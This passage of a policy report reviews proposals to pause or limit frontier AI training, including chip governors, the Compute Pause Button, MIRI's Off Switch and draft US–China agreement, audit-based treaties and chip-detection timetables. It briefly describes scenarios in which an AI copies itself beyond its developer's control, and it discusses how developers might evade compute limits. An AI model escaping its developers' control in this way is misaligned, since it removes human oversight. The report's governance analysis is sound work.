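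Several governors could share control by requiring a minimum number of signatures on each licence. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign, either could halt training on these chips by refusing. Each could also switch off the other's AI services, which might make both governments reluctant to install the chips. A simple meter cannot distinguish training from inference, so refusing new licences would stop a hospital's AI assistant along with a forbidden training run, unless the governor kept licensing small, isolated groups of chips for ordinary use.

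According to Aguirre, current chips have the hardware needed for a first version. Firmware updates, which change a chip's built-in software, could add many of the controls, but a robust system would need new chip designs.

The appendix gives an example of how all this might be introduced, beginning with a pause. The US government would ask companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. Within about a year, American rules would require companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and large clusters would need regular permission from a governor to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an international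 agency, to which the chips would eventually report directly.

The agency would agree limits with its members, and the members would give them legal force. It could lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that was safe and advisable. Aguirre suggests "provable safety guarantees" as the standard for raising it, so better monitoring alone would not allow larger models. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit would not stay useful for very long if the most advanced AI improved as quickly as image recognition, where the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. The agency would then have to cut the training limit to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP within three years.

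### The Compute Pause Button

Chip controls work only if regulators know where the chips are and have the power to act. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines chip controls with supply-chain records and trade law. The project came out of AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in June 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the whole system to fail if its technical, traceability or regulatory part is missing.

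The most ambitious technical proposal seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors it. During training, this processor issues a receipt for each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts, from the random numbers at the start of training to the finished model, gives the total computation used. This would automate much of Aguirre's accounting. The sealed boxes could also support the other technical mechanisms, some of which have simpler versions.

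| Mechanism | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap | Stops a chip when it reaches a compute limit | A developer can split a large run into smaller ones |
| Offline licence | Stops a chip that has used up its allowance, even without an internet connection | The owner may forge a licence or alter the firmware |
| Fixed set | Limits how many chips can work together or how fast they exchange data | Training over slow connections keeps improving |
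| Model locking | Encrypts a trained model so that only approved chips can run it | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that firmware licences could be ready within a year, but that the sealed hardware would take several years. They have doubts about fixed sets because Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2025 that large-scale training could achieve comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. They recommend using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that measure total compute.

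The traceability part would record the movement of chip-making machines, the output of every factory and every change in a chip's ownership. Cloud companies would check who their large customers were and what those customers planned to train. The regulatory part would license exports and limit how many advanced chips each manufacturer could produce, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs based on legitimate need.

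The parts depend on one another. If a chip is smuggled into a prohibited country, a location check reveals the move, the register identifies the last lawful owner, and the licensing authority refuses to renew the chip's allowance. Without the register, nobody would know whom to investigate, and without licensing, the chip would keep running until officials could seize it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, like Miotti and Wasil, rely on a compute threshold rather than tests of dangerous abilities, but they would use broad tests to adjust the threshold. For example, if a new model matched the previous best with a third of the compute, regulators could lower the limit accordingly. The authors call the pause temporary but set no condition for ending it.

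They argue for starting the work before a treaty exists, and cite Operation Warp Speed as a partial precedent. In 2020 this American programme paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines while trials were still running, which saved time without skipping any trials. A chip register could similarly begin as a voluntary scheme. The authors admit the comparison is imperfect, because almost everyone wanted a vaccine, while AI companies and governments have conflicting interests.

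### MIRI's Off Switch

Someone would still have to decide when to use these controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda MIRI published in May, distinguishes an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. The Halt is the stop itself, which might last decades.

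Barnett and Scher favour a Halt but saw too little political will for one in 2025, so they asked governments to preserve the option by building an Off Switch. Governments could build it without committing to use it, and those that doubted the risk of losing control of AI might still want it as protection against terrorism. The switch could have several levels, with longer or broader stops for greater dangers. These features make the proposal easier to support than an immediate Halt, but training would continue while the switch was being built, and a government that doubted the danger might never use it. Barnett and Scher warn that using it too late would be fatal.

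They divide a Halt into three stages. If an emergency had prompted it, governments would first deal with the immediate threat, such as an AI that had copied itself beyond its developer's control. A short-term pause of months or years would then give them time to build lasting controls. The United States might be able to pause alone at this stage if American companies were far ahead of Chinese ones, but if the lead were small, China would have to pause too.

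The last stage, a long-term moratorium, would have to be enforceable everywhere. Governments could lift it once they were justifiably confident that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Until then, some uses of AI could continue, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine, and the list would grow as scientists learned more. Barnett and Scher also ask whether special chips that can only run finished models would make it safe to use AI widely while training remained banned.

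The whole agenda contains about 400 research questions, and the most basic one about the Off Switch is what it should look like in detail. Without a design, Barnett and Scher write, plans for it lack a concrete goal. They also left these matters open:

- whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which legal powers
- who should control the switch, and how to stop them from using it to seize power
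- how to balance the cost of a false alarm against the danger of missing a real one
- how many chips inspectors could not find quickly, including those in military facilities
- how rival states could make sure that chip controls contained no hidden back doors
- how far dangerous models could spread before a halt became impossible

MIRI's draft agreement, published later in 2025, proposes answers to several of them.

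### A pause that depends on an audit

The conditional AI safety treaty would let public auditors decide when to stop training. Otto Barten's non-profit, the Existential Risk Observatory, first proposed it in Time in November 2024. The Observatory argued that it would be hard to win support for an immediate worldwide pause because AGI might still be far off and current AI does a lot of good. It also warned that one breakthrough could bring AGI within a few months of training, so the rules should be in place beforehand.

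Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty in March 2025, in the same paper that reviews earlier ones. States including the United States and China would require audits of every civilian or military model above a compute threshold. The countries' AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, its government would have to make sure that development stopped. If the model passed, development could continue until the next audit. Unlike Miotti and Wasil's treaty, this one would not exempt an international laboratory.

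The Time article suggests letting developers of general AI continue only if they show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% a year, or one chance in 50,000. It describes this as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser nuclear standard, a US goal of less than a 0.01% yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core. Either number would be difficult to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves from long experience, but nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control. The article's limit also applies to each model separately, so 25 models at the limit would have a combined risk of about 0.05% a year if their risks were independent.

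The treaty is ambiguous about what happens when an audit is inconclusive. One provision requires institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, while the next calls for a pause if they determine that it is unacceptable. With today's tests, institutes would probably often be unable to establish either. The first provision would then stop most frontier training, as Miotti and Wasil's rule would, while the second would let it continue, as Righetti's would.

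Governments would also have to trust one another's auditors. By early 2025 the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only with the companies' voluntary cooperation. China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Deep audits may require security clearance, so each institute might be able to examine only models from its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's judgement that an American model was safe, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's judgement of Chinese models.

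### If danger appeared before the hardware was ready

Suppose a company discovers during training that its new model is dangerous, and its chips have no location checks, meters or connection lists. Under Aguirre's plan, the US government could immediately ask companies to stop training runs above 10^27 FLOP. In March 2025 this would have stopped nothing, because no run was that large. In late 2026 it could stop the largest developers' next models, but it would not affect a dangerous model below the limit unless the government set the limit lower. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt work that endangers the public. If legislators had already passed the necessary law, judges could do this for a model of any size. Neither measure would bind a Chinese company that used Chinese chips and did no business in the United States.

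The Compute Pause Button would at first have to rely on trade controls and physical access. Governments could refuse export licences, suspend chip production and order cloud companies to turn away large customers. These measures would not stop a developer that already owned its chips. For those chips, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest network limits that need no new chips, such as slower cables, which inspectors could check. Installing them in a large data centre would take more than a day.

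The conditional treaty could bring the fastest halt if it was already in force. An institute would report the danger and the government would order the developer to stop, without special hardware. But the order would cover only the model that failed its audit, so a rival with a similar model could continue until its own auditor reached the same conclusion. Before ratification, no state would have a duty to act. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that countries meanwhile require companies to report harmful incidents and cloud providers to identify their customers. These measures would help governments notice a danger but not stop it.

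MIRI's agenda treats emergency planning as research still to be done, so it has no ready procedure for an emergency halt. It does suggest preparations, including a clear chain of command for shutting down AI training and more than one independent way to turn off a data centre. A government could arrange both without waiting for new chips. If American companies had a long enough lead, the US government could then halt their training unilaterally and use the time to negotiate. With a short lead, it would need China to stop as well, and without chip controls the two countries would have to rely on inspectors in each other's data centres.

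## Late 2025: what MIRI's draft agreement forbids and what would end it

MIRI's research agenda of May 2025 left open what a halt should forbid and who should control it. MIRI proposed answers twice before the end of the year. The first was *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI wrote partly because members of Congress had asked what laws would help. It came in September with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and it is available on the book's website. The second was the November agreement by Scher and colleagues, which keeps the treaty's limits on training but puts different governments in charge of them.

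| | Book's treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, with room for more |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The agency may object; 30 days of silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
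| Training methods in those runs | No approved list | Only methods on an approved list |
| Details of those runs | Secret unless the run breaks the treaty | Shared with the United States and China |
| Amendments | Every member state must accept | The Council must agree |

The book's treaty is designed for a world where governments have recognised the danger, so it gives many of them a vote. With a quorum of ten council members, as few as six states could change the training limits over American and Chinese objections. The book's notes mention a pact between the two leading powers as an alternative, and Scher and colleagues adopted that idea. They reasoned that a small council could change the rules quickly and that no agreement would work without both countries.

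### What the training rules allow

Article I of the November agreement forbids members to build superintelligence, which the agreement defines for legal purposes as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the practical rules count training operations:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without telling the authorities.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute, and wait for approval.
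- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train.
- Post-training, which covers any further training after a model's first large run, may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would reach the first limit in 42 minutes. Even on the faster assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach that limit and two years to reach the ceiling.

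The ceiling is below the compute used to train leading models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times as much as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a training scale they considered safe, with some margin for better algorithms. They compare the ceiling with the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which were so low that the signatories had to scrap dozens of large warships.

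By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the ceiling, and many were public, so governments could not recall every copy. Unlike Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty, the November agreement would keep these models legal but restrict changes to them. A company could keep running Llama 3.1, for example, but could retrain it with only about 1/380 of the compute that Meta originally used. The definitions do not make clear whether several small retraining runs on one model are added together. If they are not, a developer could improve an old model through many runs of just under 10^22 FLOP without reporting any of them.

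Running old models would remain legal because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much to help build superintelligence. That may not be true of later models.

For runs that need approval, inspectors from both countries would be present at the training site, and either could refuse approval. They would check that the code used only methods on the approved list, and they could not take away data or storage devices. The agreement's technical staff could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model's abilities or behaviour worried them. They could also grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work they considered safe, including runs above 10^24 FLOP.

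### Who decides, and who can block a decision

A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would do the daily work of tracking chips, approving exceptions and updating definitions. The Executive Council would set the CTB's budget and appoint its Director-General for four years. The United States and China could each veto any CTB decision.

Because AI changes quickly, the Director-General could change some rules at once if delay posed a security risk. These include the training limits, the size of chip cluster that members must declare and the boundaries of forbidden research. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so a deadlock over a stricter limit would restore the looser one. For example, if someone found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute, the Director-General could cut the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. If either country then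 withheld its approval, the ceiling would return to 10^24 a month later, even though training now needed less compute.

The consensus rule also weakens inspections. A member that suspected a hidden data centre could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. In the book's treaty, a majority could order one. The consensus rule would also seem to let either country block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

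Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence agencies to make up for this. The CTB would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, which would each form their own view. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

If one country concluded that another was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would let it take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review each action, although the country that had acted might sit on it. In 2023 Yudkowsky had called for a willingness to bomb data centres, and Article XII adds legal conditions to that idea. The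 article also applies to countries outside the agreement. Any unauthorised training that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so even a developer with harmless aims could expose its country to Protective Actions.

### The research ban and its arithmetic

As with the earlier caps, better algorithms would let developers achieve more within MIRI's limits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Over five years, that comes to:

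3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

A training run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling would then achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, more than six times the compute used to train Llama 3.1. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, the CTB would have to lower the ceiling to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below the current reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could reach it in three days. If the trend continued long enough, governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

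The estimate is uncertain. In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith writes that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, but that the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the compute needed could therefore fall by a factor of anywhere from about 20 to about 4,000. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

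Article VIII therefore restricts research that would:

- make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- allow training outside monitored sites, or help developers evade the limits
- improve the manufacture of AI chips
- make AI chips faster or more efficient

The CTB would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

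The United States has restricted knowledge in this way before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

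American and Chinese officials would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking their job changes and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists.

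If an approved training run produced a model much more capable than expected for its compute, the CTB would also have reason to suspect secret research, and it could lower the limits.

Scher and colleagues admit that a small secret team would still be hard to catch, especially if it worked on kinds of AI that need few chips. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares the problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective inspections. The Soviet Union violated it for years with a huge weapons programme. At the estimated rate of progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a halt because researchers would have less compute for experiments. AI that automates research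 could speed it up again.

### Six stages towards the agreement

The notes to the book's treaty advise against starting with smaller steps, arguing that the danger is already clear and that waiting may not make it clearer. The November report leaves more room for a gradual approach. Its Appendix C describes one in six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

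| Stage | What governments do | Verification | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The United States and China promise not to start AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; they begin to track chips | Early research | Continues |
| 2. Transparency | They exchange yearly confidential reports and announce major training runs in advance | Prototypes | Continues |
| 3. Commitments | They negotiate the training ban and the rules for chips and research | Joint tests of ways to monitor chip use | Continues |
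| 4. Agreement | The full agreement takes effect | Required | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| 5. Preparation | Researchers work on alignment, misuse and the social effects of AI | Required | Still banned |
| 6. Superintelligence | Countries apply the solutions and keep the safeguards | Presumably still required | Resumes |

On this path, governments build and test verification before they stop training. A government that adopted the full agreement immediately would instead stop training first and rely on inspectors, or on switching chips off, until better verification tools existed.

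The gradual path requires less of governments at the start, but it lets models and algorithms improve through three stages of unknown length. Scher and colleagues themselves argue against a later pause, because once a model exists that can do serious harm when run, inspectors have to control inference as well as training, which requires much more intrusive checks. Appendix C gives no timetable and does not specify how well the stage 3 tests must go before stage 4 begins.

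### What would end the training ban

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving the problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
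- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for handling mass unemployment. None of these appears in the Articles. The agreement has no end date, and the Council can amend it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore legally raise the ceiling without any evidence about safety, and either could keep the ban in place after researchers had met every condition. Miotti and Wasil's treaty at least legally required evidence of safety. In the notes to the book's treaty, MIRI explains that agreeing on how AI should eventually proceed would add difficulty, and that governments can stop a race without agreeing on that.

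Better verification alone would not meet the four conditions, because the first two depend on alignment research. It would help with misuse controls and the monitored project. If inspectors knew exactly what every AI chip was doing, the agreement would allow factories to make new chips and owners to run existing models on them, since it ties both activities to monitoring. It would still forbid a company from training a general model with 10^25 FLOP.

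Carlsmith thinks plans for a halt should include a way to approve stronger models, partly because governments are less likely to accept a halt with no clear way to end it. Carlsmith would prefer a series of decisions, each with its own safety standard, to one long pause.

Rival countries that review each other's models could learn each other's secrets, because an examiner may need to know how a developer made a new model to judge whether it is safe. A neutral regulator can keep that information secret within one country, but an international body would employ Americans and Chinese, and either government might pass what it learned to a hidden project at home. The list of approved methods should limit this danger during the halt, because permitted runs would contain few new ideas, but the danger would return when frontier training resumed. A single global project would leave less to hide, but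 Carlsmith worries that it would put too much power in one place.

### Leaving the agreement

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a member could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in jeopardy. During those 12 months, it would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. Miotti and Wasil's treaty required six months' notice and let the departing state keep its chips.

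These terms would work for a country that left over a dispute about costs, but one that left to build superintelligence would have every reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. If the departing state were the United States or China, the others would have to consider attacking a nuclear power.

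The report mentions stronger barriers that the draft does not include. The two countries could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. They could require several governments' permission for new chips to keep running, much as Aguirre proposed. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member withdrew. All three measures would make a sudden exit harder, but each country could use them against the other while the agreement was still in force, as with Aguirre's joint licences.

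### Would governments agree, and for how long?

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that many policies look politically impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect either in time. Abecassis, a co-author of the agreement, compares it to a defensive alliance and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat.

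Carlsmith offers a more specific reason for hope, arguing that a side which takes extinction seriously may prefer to wait if its rival waits. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe the AI race, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, if one of two countries races to superintelligence while the other holds back, the chance of extinction is 50%. If both hold back, the chance falls to 10%, and neither country dominates.

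Suppose a government assigns a value of 1 to a world it leads, 0 to extinction, *v* to a world its rival leads and (1 + *v*) / 2 to a world they share. Racing alone is worth 0.5 to it, and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2. Waiting is worth more whenever *v* is above about 0.11, so the government should wait unless it considers its rival's leadership almost as bad as extinction.

The calculation depends on each government believing that the danger is real, since one that dismissed it would race anyway. Each must also expect the other to wait, and verification could give it that confidence.

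MIRI and Carlsmith disagree more about how long a halt should last. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Governments could end a long halt early. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because leaders change, many groups could develop AI, and research is hard to police. He says a pause of at least a few years seems achievable, and he expects those first years to be the most useful for alignment.

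Delay can also do harm, because some 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations receive. A year of research that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would easily justify the delay, but one that cut it from 1% to 0.95% would not. MIRI's condition of expert consensus could therefore keep the ban in place long after further delay had stopped being worthwhile by this measure.

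The length of the halt also depends on whether AI can do alignment research. Carlsmith thinks AI could greatly speed up this research and wants any halt to allow its use. Scher and colleagues reply that AI may become too dangerous to trust before it is capable enough to solve the problem.

### Surveillance and the American lead

The agreement would give governments new powers to supervise data centres, approve training and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. They consider the present course more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. That comparison assumes that someone solves alignment; if nobody does, the case for accepting more surveillance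 rests on the risk of extinction.

Carlsmith agrees that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, but worries more about the research ban than about limits on chips. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was working on better algorithms, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". Scher and colleagues say they want to use non-invasive methods, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes. Those would give governments less certainty, and a secret project could gain more from each year of the halt.

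Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI. The United States could keep running its best existing models, but it could not train better ones, and the rules would generally allow chip sales to China. They answer that the lead is small, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

A small lead may still matter to a government that expects the agreement to fail. If China caught up during the halt and then withdrew, the United States would face a new race on equal terms. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too slow to admit this trade-off, which matters because an authoritarian state that won such a race might gain lasting military and economic dominance.

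## Late 2025: how MIRI's agreement would find, gather and monitor AI chips

Three articles of MIRI's November agreement set out how inspectors would check that countries obeyed its training limits. Article V requires countries to find their existing chips and gather them in declared facilities. Article VI provides for tracking new chips from the factory onwards, and Article VII for monitoring how chips are used. Appendix D adds a timetable for the search and compares ways of detecting chips.

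Inspectors would look for covered chip clusters, which are sets of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are used together on one job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building. Smaller sets could stay where they are without monitoring, as long as nobody combined them into a larger cluster or used them for forbidden training.

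### The search for existing chips

Appendix D assumes that governments would start work before the agreement took effect. They would already know about clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and would have trained inspectors and prepared buildings for chips that had to move. AI companies could install cameras and slower network links in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check them. The timetable for the search then begins with the largest clusters:

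| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring (H100-equivalents) | Time for a cluster of that size to reach 10^24 FLOP | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | 1.2 days | Staff go to the big data centres to stop anyone removing chips |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 11.7 days | Investigators trace server sales and interview data-centre builders |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days | The search reaches start-ups and research groups, and small clusters move to secure sites |
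| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years | National authorities look for the remaining small clusters, and foreign inspectors for secret state projects |

The deadlines closely follow the third column. The smallest cluster subject to each deadline would come under monitoring shortly before it could finish a run at the agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Somewhat larger clusters could finish a run before their deadline. A cluster of 99 H100s, for instance, could reach the ceiling in 118 days and complete six such runs before the two-year deadline.

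Scher and colleagues rate eleven detection methods by cluster size, separately for a country's own authorities and for foreign verifiers. These are the ones they consider very useful:

| Cluster size | For national authorities | For foreign verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, power data, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
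| 1,000 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Mandatory reports, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | Mandatory reports, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Mandatory reports, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

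Satellites can spot the largest sites by their transmission lines and waste heat. A government could try to disguise such a site as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, which need similar amounts of power, so inspectors would visit those too. Burying the power lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite images.

To find small clusters, investigators have to rely on documents and people. Sales records show who bought chips in the past few years, but are less reliable for clusters of 100 or fewer. Officials could pose as buyers or sellers to catch people trading undeclared chips, and governments could pay owners to hand chips over. Mandatory reporting rates well for clusters of every size, but it finds only the chips whose owners comply.

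Smuggled chips are a particular problem because their owners already have a reason to hide them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine American export controls significantly. If the owners of 100,000 smuggled chips kept them in groups of 16, investigators would have to find 6,250 places, none large enough to count as a covered cluster. Article V forbids countries to split up clusters to avoid monitoring, but keeping chips in a group that had always been small would not break any rule.

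Foreign verifiers also have to judge whether a government searched honestly. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the agreement appeared, Scher (2025) is confident about large data centres but calls the prospects for smaller ones unclear. For example, if China announced that its citizens had handed in their chips, the United States would have no easy way to check. Scher thinks outsiders could verify some of this police work but expects verification to be hard.

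Inspectors would be monitoring most chips long before they were monitoring most clusters. Suppose a country has five data centres with 50,000 H100s each and 2,000 clusters with 50 each. On day 1, inspectors would monitor 250,000 of its 350,000 chips, or 71%, but only five of its 2,005 clusters. Appendix D uses data on AI supercomputers to estimate a similarly uneven real-world distribution. This makes the early deadlines valuable, but the remaining chips still matter because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

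### Two deadlines for the same chips

Article V sets a shorter deadline than Appendix D. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate, list and consolidate all its covered clusters. It would also have to give the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) a register of their locations, chip types, serial numbers and network links. Appendix D allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A country that followed the appendix could therefore be violating Article V from day 121.

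One way to reconcile the two is to treat reporting and searching as separate tasks. Under Appendix D, owners should have reported all covered clusters by day 100, so the rest of the two years could be for finding owners who had not. But Article V requires countries to find and consolidate the clusters by day 120, not just collect reports. If American intelligence found an undeclared 50-chip cluster in China on day 200, it would be unclear from the text whether China had broken the agreement or was still carrying it out.

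The shorter deadline would be much safer if countries could meet it. An unmonitored cluster would need about 97 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in 120 days, so most small clusters would come under monitoring before they could reach it. However, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. A final treaty could require owners to report their chips within 120 days and give governments two years to search for unreported chips, but according to the notes to Article V, staged deadlines would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

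### Why 16 chips?

Scher and colleagues chose the size limit to fit the training limits. They assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the size at which a developer needs approval, and two years to reach 10^24. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days and five years. The owner of an unmonitored set could therefore easily do a small run without the required approval, but would need years to exceed the 10^24 ceiling.

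Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because there would be more clusters to find and they would be smaller. MIRI had earlier considered a limit of eight, which Scher used in the August talk, and the agreement would let the CTB lower the limit to eight again.

Others thought the limit should be higher. When MIRI announced the agreement on the forum LessWrong, one commenter calculated how long 16 H100s would take to match the largest known training run, of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

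5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,981 years

The commenter argued that models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the agreement could safely allow more. If the aim was to keep anyone with unmonitored chips about 50 years away from the frontier, and algorithms became ten times as efficient, the limit could be 64 H100s. The commenter added that 16 chips would not have enough memory for a frontier run anyway.

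A co-author of the agreement replied that the calculation should use 8-bit numbers, which halves the estimate to about 1,000 years. The larger difference is that MIRI wants to stop runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the size the commenter had in mind, and 64 H100s could complete a run of that size in six months. A government that accepted the higher chip limit would in practice have to accept a higher limit on training too.

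Algorithmic progress weakens the objection further. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, they will be ten times as efficient in just over two years. With the algorithms available after five years, 16 chips could match today's largest run in about four years instead of 1,000, and 64 chips could do it in about one. So the commenter's limit is reasonable only if the agreement's research ban works well.

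Someone could also link several small sets of chips. Completing a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes about 130 H100s, which could be spread across nine sites of 16 or three sites of 64. The agreement counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would not visit these sites and could easily miss the connection. A person might instead buy single chips until they had enough for a covered cluster. The draft asks countries only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales, because MIRI expects few H100-class chips to remain outside known clusters.

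### Bringing the chips together

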